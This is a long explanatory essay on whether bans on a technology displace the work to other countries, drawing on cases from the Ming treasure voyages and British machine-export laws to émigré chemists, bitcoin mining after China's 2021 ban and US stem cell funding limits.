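Transferring Chinese shipbuilding to Europe would have required people to move. In a passage Williams quotes in *Why The Ming Sea Voyages Led To Nothing*, the historian David Landes describes Chinese shipwrights as mostly illiterate craftsmen who taught apprentices by example, using wooden models. A European therefore could not have learned much from their written plans, and no known record places Chinese shipwrights in fifteenth-century Lisbon. Chinese and European ships were also very different. If the traditional figures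 are right, the largest treasure ships were about 400 feet long, compared with 85 feet for Columbus's *Santa Maria*.

The best-known version of the transfer story comes from Gavin Menzies, a retired naval officer, who claimed that a Chinese fleet reached Italy in 1434 and set off the Renaissance. *A Global Mission Refused?*, Everdell's review of books on the Ming voyages, calls him "a true mythmonger". Even if Menzies were right, Europe would have learned from a Chinese voyage, and China's decision to end its voyages would have kept Europe from learning more. The early Portuguese expeditions developed in parallel with China's.

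### The Indian Ocean without a Chinese fleet

China's absence could still have helped the Portuguese once they reached Asia. The Macmillan textbook argues that this absence cleared their way into the Indian Ocean, where the only naval power they eventually faced was the Ottoman Empire. Da Gama arrived in 1498 with four ships and perhaps 170 men, while Zheng He had commanded hundreds of ships and many thousands of men. A hostile fleet of that size would almost certainly have stopped da Gama. If such a fleet would also have stopped his successors, Portugal's gains in Asia count as displacement, even though no Chinese ships or shipwrights went to Europe.

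Da Gama reached India 65 years after the last treasure fleet returned to China. China had sent seven fleets in 28 years, and none sailed between 1424 and 1431, so the Indian Ocean was often without one even during the programme. To have a fleet off India when da Gama arrived, the court would have had to fund loss-making voyages for another two generations while it fought the Mongols in the north. A Ming government able and willing to do that would have differed from the real one in many other ways, so the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of the decision to end the voyages.

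The fleet might not have fought the Portuguese, either. China sent the treasure voyages to seek tribute rather than colonies, and a Chinese admiral might have treated da Gama as one more foreign envoy. Conflict would have become more likely when the Portuguese began using force to monopolise trade.

Real battles give mixed evidence about who would have won. The Ming victories over the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522 show that Chinese fleets could beat small European squadrons near their own coast. By 1517, however, the Portuguese had fought off Turkish fleets sent to keep them out of the Indian Ocean, according to a Penguin world history that Williams quotes. The Turks did better in the Red Sea, where narrow waters suited their oared galleys. A powerful state could keep the Portuguese out of particular waters without ending their expansion.

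China's retreat did not leave a gap in trade either. Chinese merchants were still active in Southeast Asia, and Arab traders already supplied India with better goods than da Gama had brought. China had withdrawn a large navy that visited from time to time. Its absence probably made Portugal's entry into Asia easier, though nobody can estimate by how much. It did not help Spain conquer the Americas, because no Chinese fleet had been guarding the Atlantic.

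### How Columbus found a sponsor

In *How to Organize a Rich and Successful Group*, Jared Diamond (2000) compares China to a gigantic island. The order to stop the voyages and dismantle the shipyards applied to the whole country, and no neighbouring Chinese state could continue the voyages. Europe had roughly 2,000 principalities, so a ruler who rejected a useful technology risked losing to one who adopted it. If he regretted the decision, he could get the technology back from a neighbouring state.

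Columbus is the main example. In *How to Get Rich*, Diamond says that Columbus was refused in Italy, France and Portugal, then by two Spanish dukes, and then by the king and queen of Spain, who gave him three small ships when he asked again. The story is simplified, and Diamond may have the order of the refusals wrong, but the argument depends only on Columbus having had several people to ask.

If each request has a 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one of seven independent requests succeeds is 68%. Having several rulers also makes it less likely that all voyages will end. If each ruler has a 50% chance of ending his country's voyages, a single emperor has a 50% chance of ending them all, but the chance that five kings, deciding independently, all end theirs is only about 3%.

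European courts were not fully independent of one another. They could reject Columbus for the same reasons, which would make his seventh request less likely to succeed than the calculation assumes. After he succeeded, their influence on one another encouraged expansion. By Diamond's count, eleven European countries soon joined the competition for colonies, because one voyage had shown the others what they might gain.

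Diamond overstates how much an emperor could stop. The Ming court ended its own voyages but never managed to end private trade. Political unity matters most for projects that need a large sponsor and have uncertain returns, such as exploring an untested route across the Atlantic.

Unity made China's programme easy to end, but it also made a programme of that scale possible. A single ruler has more money to spend, and the emperor who launched Zheng He's fleet did not have to persuade a second government. No European court in 1405 could have assembled a comparable fleet.

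### Why China had one ruler and Europe had many

Diamond attributes the political difference to geography. Europe has large peninsulas and islands, and mountain ranges such as the Alps and Pyrenees divide it. China has a smoother coast and two great rivers that canals soon connected. In a later book, Hoffman objects that China is more mountainous. More than 33% of its traditional farming heartland lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6% of Europe.

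Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues built a simulation to test the geographical argument. They divided the world into more than 65,000 hexagonal cells and began in 1000 BCE with every cell as a separate state. Wars break out more often on productive land, and states with more resources are more likely to win. Mountains, seas and extreme temperatures make conquest harder, and border cells sometimes break away. The researchers ran the model 30 times, each for 500 five-year steps, ending in 1500.

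They measured unity by squaring each state's share of a region's cells and adding the results. A region controlled by one state scores 1, while a region split equally among five states scores 0.2. In the simulations, China passes 0.5 around the year 500 and approaches 1 by the end, while Europe stays at about 0.2.

When the researchers then removed the obstacles to conquest, Europe still unified more slowly than China. China also stayed ahead when they kept the obstacles but made all land equally productive. The difference disappeared only when they made both changes. This answers Hoffman's objection, because the location of mountains matters more than their total area. China's mountains lie mainly in the south and west, and its northern plain is flat and productive enough for a state there to grow strong and conquer the rest. Europe's good land is scattered, with barriers between several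 possible centres of power.

In *Escape from Rome*, the historian Walter Scheidel gives political division an even larger role. He argues that Europe broke with its own past and with the usual pattern elsewhere when no empire on Rome's scale returned. In his account, division kept any single ruler from stopping innovation, and military competition encouraged new institutions. The simulation by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues supports his premise. When they started it from the political map of 250 CE and added random crises, a collapsed Roman Empire never re-formed, while China reunified after every collapse.

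In its basic form, the model wrongly predicts large empires in sub-Saharan Africa, Argentina and the eastern United States, and the researchers had to add assumptions about disease and the spread of maize to correct this. It also fails to predict the Mongol Empire. Geography did not guarantee unity in China, which was unified for only 1,142 of the 2,132 years after 221 BCE. More importantly, the model does not include explorers, shipyards or voyages. It makes Diamond's first step more plausible, that China was likely to have one ruler in 1433 and Europe several, but it cannot test whether the number of rulers decided who crossed the oceans.

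### Hoffman's account of military competition

Hoffman doubts that competition alone explains Europe's advantage. He models two rulers who decide whether to fight over a prize worth P, which could be territory, trade or glory. A ruler who fights pays a fixed cost b to set up an army, a navy and a tax system. He also pays a political cost c for every unit of resources he raises, because taxpayers and local elites resist. His chance of winning equals his share of the resources that the two sides raise. Both rulers fight if

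P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

where c₂ is the higher of the two political costs. If the costs are equal, the prize must be worth at least four times the fixed cost. If one ruler's political costs are twice the other's, it must be worth at least nine times as much.

In the model, the two rulers together spend P/(c₁ + c₂), and each unit of spending gives them another chance to find a military improvement, which both sides can later copy. Frequent wars therefore produce little progress if rulers spend little on them. For a technology to advance, rulers also have to fight with it, and it has to be new enough to improve.

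Between 1500 and 1799, China was at war with foreign enemies 56% of the time, compared with 52% for France and 53% for England. But without its wars against nomads, China's figure falls to 3%. Muskets and cannon were of little use against horsemen who could ride off into the steppe, so China relied on mounted archers, whose weapons had been around for more than two thousand years. China also collected less revenue per person. In 1578 its central government collected the equivalent of 3.56 grams of silver per person, while England collected 10.47 and France 16.65. By 1776 England was collecting about 26 times as much per person as China.

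These figures come from long after 1433, but the reasoning suggests that more treasure voyages would not have kept China level with Europe. The fleets had no naval rival to learn from, and China's main enemy was in the north. According to a review of Hoffman's later book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, he sets aside China's turn inward as an explanation and points instead to low taxes and the cost of defending against nomads.

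India is a difficult case for any theory that credits political division alone. Its states fought almost constantly in the eighteenth century and bought the latest weapons, yet most of the improvements came from Europe. Diamond concludes that Europe had an intermediate, "optimal" degree of fragmentation and India had too much. He does not say how to identify the best degree in advance, so his theory could fit almost any outcome. Hoffman argues more specifically that disputes over succession made victory less valuable to Indian rulers and that local elites kept much of the revenue. But he has no tax data for India and cannot directly observe how politically difficult it was for rulers to raise revenue, so this part of his argument is hard to check.

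He also corrects one of Diamond's examples. Diamond says that no neighbour threatened Japan, so its warrior class could restrict gunmaking until the country had no guns left. According to Hoffman, the shoguns who unified Japan in the early seventeenth century disarmed the population but kept their own guns and required the lords to have them. Guns stopped improving because the wars had ended. Before unification, Japanese soldiers had worked out how to keep up continuous musket fire about twenty years earlier than Europeans did.

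Hoffman's argument explains how Europeans could seize and hold distant ports better than it explains why they looked for them. Better cannon would not have given Columbus a sponsor or a reason to sail.

### Profit, silver and the Americas

Other critics think that the number of rulers matters less than what the sailors found. Williams, in a self-published essay, argues that the Chinese expeditions discovered nothing new or very profitable, while the Spanish found gold and silver in the Americas and the Portuguese made vast profits from spices. Europeans also had more to gain from reaching Asia, because they wanted its goods while Asians wanted little that Europe made. People in Calicut laughed at the presents da Gama had brought for their king. American silver later gave Europeans something they could sell in Asia.

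Profit also explains why Chinese merchants did not take over the treasure fleets' routes. *Why China Didn't Rule the Waves* (2016), an unsigned article in Global Trade Magazine, says that they traded porcelain and silk for Indian goods at ports partway along the route, which let them return within a season. A longer voyage could strand a ship for months until the monsoon winds changed. The article also points to expensive timber, but its figures are for the eighteenth century, too late to explain a decision made in the fifteenth.

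The timing also limits the argument from profit. The Portuguese spent 83 years on their voyages before da Gama reached India, so Asian profits cannot have paid for those voyages, although African gold and the hope of reaching Asia may have sustained them. American silver explains why European governments rushed to follow Columbus, but he had to find a sponsor before anyone knew the silver was there. Diamond's argument is strongest for that earlier period, because rulers needed much less persuading once the profits were large.

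### What changes when knowledge spreads in days

The evidence favours a limited version of Diamond's argument. Europe's political division gave explorers more potential sponsors for uncertain voyages, and profit and military rivalry sustained the successful ones. China's absence may have helped the Portuguese in Asia, but the end of the Chinese voyages did not prompt any known European expedition.

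The small displacement that followed China's retreat is poor evidence that modern restrictions displace equally little. The Portuguese did not reach the Chinese coast until about 80 years after the last treasure voyage, so they had almost no chance to hire Chinese shipwrights. A foreign laboratory today can learn of a ban within days, read the banned group's publications and offer its staff jobs. The fifteenth-century record doesn't show how many would accept, because the shipwrights were too far away to receive such offers.

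The number of independent sponsors probably matters as much now as it did for Columbus. But governments that quickly learn of one another's discoveries learn of one another's fears and bans too. If several refuse a project for the same reason, a scientist who can ask seven governments may have little more chance of finding a sponsor than a scientist who can ask only one.

Skills also spread more slowly than news. In the eighteenth century, Spain wanted a French method of boring cannon from solid castings, which made the guns more accurate. France was an ally and a neighbour, and the Swiss founder who had perfected the method was willing to export it. According to Hoffman, the founder still had to contract to bring a whole group of skilled workers, and he obtained the right to impose heavy penalties on any who quit.

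## How skilled workers carry restricted knowledge abroad

Spain had to bring in skilled workers to acquire the French method of boring cannon, and restricted work can spread to other countries in the same way. A ban or an expulsion makes a skill worth less at home, so some of the people who have it leave. They can resume their work only where somebody will pay them and they can find the materials, equipment and co-workers they need. A shipwright who moves to a country without timber or a shipyard will probably have to change trades.

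The number of specialists who emigrate after a ban is a poor guide to how much work moves abroad. Suppose a ban ends the work of 100 specialists, 30 of them emigrate, and 15 of those find jobs in their old field. If those jobs would otherwise have gone unfilled, the work of 15 people has moved abroad and the displacement rate is 0.15. If the foreign employers would have hired local people anyway, the rate is 0. If the jobs are new and each emigrant hired also draws two local people into the field, the ban has added the work of 45 people abroad and the rate is 0.45.

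### Britain's bans on emigration and machine exports

Britain spent more than a century trying to stop skilled workers from taking their trades abroad. Its laws protected a commercial lead rather than public safety, and manufacturers could still use the same machinery at home. Workers' skills were therefore still valuable in Britain, and foreign employers had to tempt them away. The case shows how hard it is to keep knowledge inside a country, but it is much weaker evidence of how many people leave when their own government bans their work.

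In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) reconstructed the policy from the records of the Board of Trade, the government department that did much to coordinate it. Parliament kept extending the laws to more trades until the end of the eighteenth century.

| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1718 | Forbids the recruitment of skilled workers for foreign countries |
| 1774–1782 | Passes several Acts against the export of textile tools and machines |
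| 1785–1786 | Extends the export bans to metalworking, then to equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods |
| 1799 | Treats recruiting coal miners for work abroad like recruiting manufacturing workers |
| 1824 | Ends the ban on the emigration of skilled workers |
| 1843 | Ends the ban on exporting machinery |

The machinery bans were an early form of technology denial, which means withholding equipment, materials or knowledge from another country. Since 1945, states have usually done this through export controls.

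Parliament was often reacting to earlier losses. John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings, worked for the French government for several decades. According to *On Early Technology Transfer*, a history from the European industrial heritage network ERIH, he collected samples and tools and persuaded experienced English workmen to move to France. *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history of the rivalry between the two countries, describes how Parliament responded with further Acts but France kept acquiring British workers and machines.

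Customs officers had to catch the emigrants at the ports, but a worker could get past them by lying under oath. Jeremy found few documented cases of this. In one, a cutler named Samuel Mearbeck wrote to his mother from Boston in 1817 that American customs officers had asked how he got out of England with his tools. He had answered with a line from a satirical poem that blames a false oath on whoever demanded it. Smugglers also shipped heavy machinery from major ports and could buy insurance, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, an online summary of Jeremy's research.

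Successful evasion seldom left a record, so it is hard to say how much got out. Jeremy concludes that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. One contradiction was that, after 1824, a mechanic could legally emigrate and build abroad a machine that he might not have been allowed to export until 1843.

Samuel Slater's career gives some idea of the delay. Slater trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill and emigrated to the United States in 1789, although the law forbade it. In Rhode Island he joined Moses Brown, a merchant who owned spinning machines but had nobody who could make them work properly. By the end of 1790, Slater had built working versions of the machinery that Richard Arkwright had patented in England in 1769. The United States therefore got Arkwright's method about 21 years late. The law didn't cause all of that delay, because the two countries were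 at war for eight of those years and the method was still spreading within Britain.

Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* likewise finds several causes in the Philadelphia region between 1770 and 1820. Market conditions, technical difficulties, and deliberate efforts to help or obstruct the transfer all influenced which British inventions local businessmen acquired and when. Slater succeeded partly because Brown could supply money and customers and mainly lacked skill. Brown's idle machines were typical. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* reports that foreign buyers often still needed experienced British workers after obtaining British machines or designs.

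Many British industrialists opposed the bans. They lost foreign sales, and they expected the bans to make other countries try harder to develop their own machinery.

### The chemists Germany dismissed after 1933

Slater's biography shows that he built the machines, but not how soon another emigrant would have built them if he had stayed in Derbyshire. The same problem affects the most famous case of displaced scientists. Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Hans Bethe, who all left Nazi Germany, were central figures in the American atomic bomb project. Their biographies are strong evidence that they mattered, but biographers choose people who succeeded and cannot observe how the project would have gone without them.

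*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) examines a comparable case in chemistry. On 7 April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors, and it extended the policy to Austria in 1938. By 1941, German and Austrian universities had dismissed 93 of their 535 academic chemists. Most were Jewish, and most of the others had a Jewish spouse. The policy made these chemists' skills almost worthless at home, even though the government had not restricted chemistry itself.

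They were concentrated in the United States and Britain. Twenty-six became professionally active in each country, and no other country or region in the study received more than six. Even in the United States, only 13 of the 26 obtained patents during the half-century the study covers.

The economists examined patents from 1920 to 1970 by inventors in the United States, across 166 technical fields in which German or Austrian academic chemists had patented. The chemists who emigrated to the United States had patents in 60 of these fields, and the other 106 served as the comparison group. The economists excluded the émigrés' own patents from the count.

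| Average patents by US inventors per field and year | Before 1933 | From 1933 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields with émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| Other German chemists' fields | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

The number of patents a year rose by about 108 more in the émigrés' fields than in the comparison fields. After the economists allowed for the age of each field, foreign patenting, and agreements between firms to share patents, the difference fell to 75.4, or 31% of the average in the comparison fields.

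This comparison is better evidence of causation than a biography because, like Kung and Ma's study of piracy, it removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a general boom in American chemistry. The Nazi government also decided when the chemists lost their jobs, so the timing did not depend on American demand for them.

The émigrés could still have chosen American fields that were about to grow for other reasons. The economists therefore used the dismissed chemists' pre-1933 patents to predict which fields the émigrés would be active in. The chemists had chosen those fields before anyone knew they would have to leave. This method gives an increase of 71%, although the estimate is much less precise.

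Moser and colleagues think the higher estimate may mean that émigrés often ended up in less promising fields. For example, the chemical company Du Pont rejected the leading biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish. The higher estimate also reflects only fields where the chemists' earlier work led to later American patents, so it is not simply a corrected version of the 31%.

A more serious reason for doubt is that growth had begun before the émigrés arrived. When the economists accounted for each field's earlier trend, many of the estimates for individual years were no longer statistically significant, although the years taken together still showed an effect. The evidence that the émigrés increased American invention is strong, but 31% is not an exact measurement.

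Most of the extra patents came from new inventors. An additional 58 American inventors a year entered each émigré field, and about three-quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 fields. Americans who were already patenting before 1933 did not become more productive. The émigrés' collaborators kept patenting heavily through the 1950s, by which time most of the émigrés were nearing retirement.

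Newcomers don't always have this effect. Moser and colleagues cite research by Borjas and Doran on the Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. Established American mathematicians in the same fields then published less, possibly because the newcomers competed with them for a fixed supply of journal space and other resources. New chemists could enter a growing industry, which may explain some of the difference.

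Earlier work by Waldinger found that German departments that dismissed scientists produced less research for a long time afterward, largely because they hired weaker replacements. This loss can't be compared with the gain in American patents to get a displacement rate, because the two are measured in different units. Patent data also can't settle how much the émigré physicists contributed to the bomb, because their work was often secret and rarely patented.

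### Skills that written instructions do not convey

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and personal contact, unlike explicit knowledge, which they can write down and copy. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. If a country stopped designing weapons and its designers trained no successors, the books would survive, but much of the skill would die with the designers. To start again, the country would partly have to reinvent the weapons.

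MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* draws its historical evidence from countries that tried to copy the first American bomb. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist working on the American project, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that the Soviet programme still took four years, slightly longer than the original American one, despite excellent physicists and Stalin's full support. Britain took even longer, although it had scientists who had worked on the American bomb.

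Some of the Soviet delay came from having to build a nuclear industry amid the damage of the Second World War, not from a lack of tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this was a massive effort. The British case suggests that even experienced people can't quickly reproduce a large project without the industry and many colleagues who supported it. Both cases weaken the idea that a rival with stolen plans can catch up almost at once. But four years is not long, and MacKenzie and Spinardi do not rule out that someone could make a crude weapon reasonably quickly.

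The Soviet collapse left many weapons scientists unemployed while Libya, North Korea and Pakistan had nuclear weapons programmes under way. Carrigan (2007) reports in *Learning to build the bomb* that the feared mass exodus to such countries never happened, although many former Soviet scientists did emigrate to the West. The United States had funded programmes to give weapons scientists peaceful work, but progress was slow, so these programmes are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

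According to Carrigan, successful nuclear programmes almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. They usually sent some of their own scientists abroad for training, often as part of a civilian energy programme, and then brought them home. South Africa did this in the 1960s, partly through an American scheme to share peaceful nuclear technology. Governments that worried about Russian experts moving abroad paid little attention to foreign students who came to train. By 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

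A lasting ban can also cause people to lose the skills needed to reverse it. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes this loss of tacit knowledge among the changes that could make nuclear disarmament harder to undo. China's largest shipyards had lost their skills in much the same way. A restriction that people expect to end within a few years would have less of this effect, because specialists could wait for the work to return.

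### How Japan learned from books

Japan's industrialisation is evidence that people can learn much useful technical knowledge from books. A government therefore may not be able to contain a technology by keeping its experts at home, as it could if all such knowledge were tacit. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, 84% of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, and 71 books were in Arabic.

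Japan began with very few technical books. Its translators lacked words for things such as the telegraph, and they all needed to use the same new ones. The government produced English–Japanese dictionaries in the 1860s and early 1870s and then supported a large translation effort. About 74% of the people known to have translated technical books between 1870 and 1885 were government employees. By 1890 Japanese had more technical books than any language except English and French. The share of manufactured goods in Japan's exports tripled between 1883 and 1896.

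Many other things were changing in Japan at the time, so the economists compared industries. They measured how closely the wording of each industry's English technical manuals matched summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile manuals matched the patents closely, while charcoal manuals did not, so textile makers had more to gain from reading about British technology. Between 1880 and 1910, Japanese exports grew about 12 percentage points a year faster, and productivity grew 1.2 points faster, in an industry that scored one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between industries) higher on this measure.

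The pattern appeared in Japan only after the translations became plentiful. The economists found a similar but smaller effect in places where people spoke one of the four leading technical languages, and on average no effect elsewhere. They conclude that technical knowledge in a language people could read was probably necessary for modern industry to spread, but not sufficient.

But Japan was also acquiring tacit knowledge. Its government hired some 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers and sent students and officials abroad. One Japanese purchasing agent said the country needed "a live machine", meaning a foreign instructor, as well as a dead one.

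Juhász and colleagues argue that these and other reforms came too early to explain the sudden growth of the 1880s, since many were in place by 1875. This argument is less convincing for education, because Japan founded an engineering college in 1871 and made elementary school compulsory in 1872, so their graduates would have reached the factories at about the time growth took off. Engineers who had studied British textbooks would also have helped most in the industries where British technology was most useful. The study gives good evidence that technical learning mattered, but it can't fully separate the effect of the books from that of the people who taught others to use them.

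Britain lifted its ban on exporting machinery in 1843, before Japan opened to Western trade in the 1850s. Legal access alone did not bring modern industry to Japan or to most other countries. In one early project, the adviser Ishikawa Masatatsu could not read an English book on cotton spinning, so a translator spent a year putting it into Dutch. Ishikawa's mill opened 11 years after his appointment. A technology may spread slowly even when no government restricts it, so part of the delay that seems to follow a ban would have happened anyway.

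### China's long hold on silk-making

China kept silk-making from the Mediterranean world for much longer than Britain kept its spinning machines from other countries. Chinese silk reached western buyers by about the first century BCE, but they did not learn to make it for about another six hundred years. According to later accounts, emperors made revealing the methods punishable by death, though it is uncertain how strictly they enforced such a rule.

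The laws probably mattered less than biology and distance. A foreign producer needed silkworms, mulberry leaves to feed them, and people who knew how to rear the worms and unwind the thread. Silkworm eggs were a chokepoint, an input that a technology needs and only a few suppliers can provide. Traders usually passed silk westward in stages, so a Roman buyer had little chance of meeting or hiring a Chinese silk worker. British textile workers, by comparison, lived a short voyage from France, whose government was paying Holker to recruit them. Silk-making reached Korea and Japan, which had much closer contact with China, centuries before it reached the Mediterranean.

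According to the Byzantine historian Procopius, monks finally brought silkworm eggs to Constantinople in about 552. The Byzantine government then also guarded the methods, and most of Europe had no silk industry for several more centuries.

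## How laboratories and companies move to more permissive countries

A skilled worker who emigrates needs an employer abroad. A laboratory or company is already an employer, so it can continue restricted work in another country if it can bring its staff, equipment and money or find them there. But it also has more to lose by leaving, because it may have customers at home, buildings it can't move, and employees whose families don't want to relocate.

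### The choice between moving, complying and stopping

Suppose a company has a project that earns $10 million a year, and obeying a new safety rule would cost it $4 million a year. Moving abroad would cost $12 million once, plus $2 million a year in lost customers and extra travel. If the company expects the rule to last five years, it earns $30 million by staying and $28 million by moving, so it stays. If it expects the rule to last ten years, it earns $60 million by staying and $68 million by moving, so it leaves. A rule that companies expect to be temporary therefore drives away fewer of them than one they expect to be permanent.

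Under a ban, the same company would earn nothing by staying, so it would move even for five years. But the government could also bar imports of the product. If that raises the yearly loss from moving to $9 million, the company would earn only $10 million in ten years abroad. That doesn't cover the cost of the move, so it gives up the project. Access to the home market is therefore one of the strongest controls a government has, if the market is large and customers can't travel to buy the product.

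Most companies can move only part of their work. A company can keep its old laboratory and build the next one abroad, pay a foreign partner to do the work, or send away only the step that the law forbids. These smaller moves are harder to observe than an office closing.

### Research tax credits in the American states

American states compete for research by offering tax credits, which reduce a company's tax bill based on how much research it does there. Minnesota introduced the first in 1982, and 32 states had one by 2006. A credit is roughly the reverse of a restriction, because it makes research cheaper in one state and so relatively more expensive everywhere else.

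The economist Daniel Wilson (2009), in *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, used company research spending from 1981 to 2004 to estimate how much research state tax credits attract and where it comes from. He found that a 1% rise in the cost of research in a state eventually reduced research spending there by about 2.5%, while a 1% rise in competing states' costs increased it by about as much. A state that raises its credit rate by one percentage point gains 3–4% more research in the long run, nearly all of it from other states. If every state raised its credit together, total American research would hardly change.

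Wilson describes the loss as a 3–4% fall in research outside the state. Taken literally, that would far exceed the state's gain, because the other states together do much more research than any single state. His equations imply a smaller loss. If the fifty states and the District of Columbia were all the same size and competed equally, a 3.5% gain in one would reduce research in each of the other fifty by about 0.07%.

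If we again assume that states are of equal size, the displacement rate is the response to other states' costs divided by the response to a state's own costs. Wilson's most precise estimates of this rate are between 1.10 and 1.15. He could not statistically distinguish the two responses, so a rate of about 1 fits his data well. Allowing for shocks that hit all states in the same year gives ratios from 1.4 to 3.7, but their margins of error are so wide that they add little.

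States might have changed their credits because research was already falling, which would distort the results. Wilson repeated the analysis using earlier costs, which current spending could not have influenced, and got very similar results. He could not tell whether companies closed laboratories in one state and opened them in another or just shifted budgets between existing laboratories. He also did not settle how readily companies move research between countries, although he thought large multinationals might do so fairly easily.

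Moving between American states is unusually easy. Employees need no visa, the company keeps the same currency and federal regulators, and it can still sell its products in the state it left. The companies Wilson studied were also responding to small changes in price, and a company that shifts part of its budget to get a tax credit may not be willing to leave the country over a ban.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

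Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to add transactions to a shared ledger, and the winners receive new coins. In April 2021 China had a little under half of the world's mining power. That June the Chinese government cracked down on mining, which used a great deal of electricity.

*New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Michel Rauchs, 2021) reports that China's share of bitcoin mining was already falling sharply before the crackdown. A before-and-after comparison would therefore overstate the crackdown's effect.

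| Share of world mining power | April 2021 | August 2021 | September 2021 to January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.84% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.22% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11% | 4.66% |

The April and August figures come from Rauchs, and the later ones from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, where he worked. If a country with half of all mining power switches off its machines, every other country's share doubles even if no machines move. Between April and August, the American share rose by a factor of 2.1 and the Russian share by only 1.6, so most of the change could have happened without miners moving to the United States or Kazakhstan.

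Better evidence that mining had moved came later, when the Cambridge centre reported that total mining power had recovered to a new record by April 2022. Miners had therefore replaced the capacity the ban removed, though they would have added some of the new capacity even without the ban because the business was growing.

China also kept more mining than the first figures showed. Its recorded share fell to zero in July 2021, but the Cambridge centre put it at 21.11% for September 2021 to January 2022, second only to the United States. Miners appear to have used overseas proxies, which made their machines seem to be in another country, until they thought it was safe to stop, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*. Some of the mining that seemed to have moved abroad that summer had therefore probably never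 left China. These shares are the latest in the series, but they are more than four years old and a poor guide to where miners work now.

Displacement is almost automatic in bitcoin mining because the network issues new coins on a fixed schedule, however many machines are running. When Chinese miners shut down, the remaining miners earned more per machine, which gave them a reason to buy more. If miners keep adding machines until the cost of running them equals the reward, the total number of machines equals the value of the reward divided by the cost of running each one. Suppose one country has 50 of the world's 100 machines and bans mining, and expansion elsewhere makes each machine 10% more expensive to run. The total falls to 100/1.1, or about 91. Other countries have added 41 machines to replace 50, a displacement rate of 0.82.

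Mining is also much easier to move than a laboratory. The machines are standard, fit in shipping containers, need few staff, and can run anywhere with electricity and an internet connection. A biologist's equipment may be just as portable, but a foreign biologist, unlike a foreign miner, does not automatically earn more when American competitors stop.

### American stem cell research after 2001

In 1998 scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them meant destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research only on existing lines of these cells. Scientists could still use private or state money to create and study new lines. People objected to the research on moral grounds rather than because they feared it was dangerous, but the policy was sudden and affected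 this field but not neighbouring ones, which makes its effects easier to measure.

Complying was expensive, because a scientist with federal grants who wanted to use newer cell lines needed a separate laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies. Fred Gage, who studied brain cells at the Salk Institute in California, cut back his work rather than moving it elsewhere. "I'm limiting my effort in this field", he told The Scientist in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

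In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern estimated the size of the loss. They counted the papers, up to 2007, that cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells. They compared these with citations to 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields belong to cell biology and took off in the United States in 1998, but the funding limits did not affect RNA interference, so the comparison allows for any general decline in the American share of science.

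American stem cell research fell 35–40% below the level the comparison predicted. The gap was widest in 2002 and 2003, at about 59%, and averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 Furman and colleagues could no longer detect it. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, while those at other American institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Much of the recovery therefore came from private American money replacing federal money, so it was not a case of research moving abroad.

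These estimates measure American output relative to output elsewhere, so they can't be used to calculate a displacement rate. Suppose American and foreign scientists would each have produced 100 papers without the limits. If the limits cut American output to 60 and foreign output stayed at 100, American output would be 60% of foreign output and the displacement rate would be 0. If American output fell to 75 and foreign output rose to 125, the ratio would still be 60%, but the displacement rate would be 1 because every lost paper would have reappeared abroad.

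Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, instead counted published papers up to 2010. Their count includes papers that Furman and colleagues would have missed, because it covers work that didn't need to cite the founding research. They found a lag in the early 2000s but no significant overall effect on American research. They divided other countries into those with flexible policies, such as Britain, Israel and China, and those with constrained policies, such as Germany, Japan and France.

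| Share of papers | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

Countries that restricted the research itself, usually by law, lost the most. The United States, which had removed one source of funding, kept its usual share. As with bitcoin, though, one group's share must rise when another's falls, so the flexible countries' large share doesn't prove that they did extra work. They may only have continued as before while others held back.

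Collaboration is more direct evidence that scientists responded. Furman and colleagues found that the number of papers by all-American teams fell the most after 2001, while the number with foreign co-authors fell in 2001 but not afterwards. Vakili and colleagues found that American scientists in the field worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the comparison fields. Joint projects let the foreign partner do work that the American could not do with federal money, without either having to emigrate.

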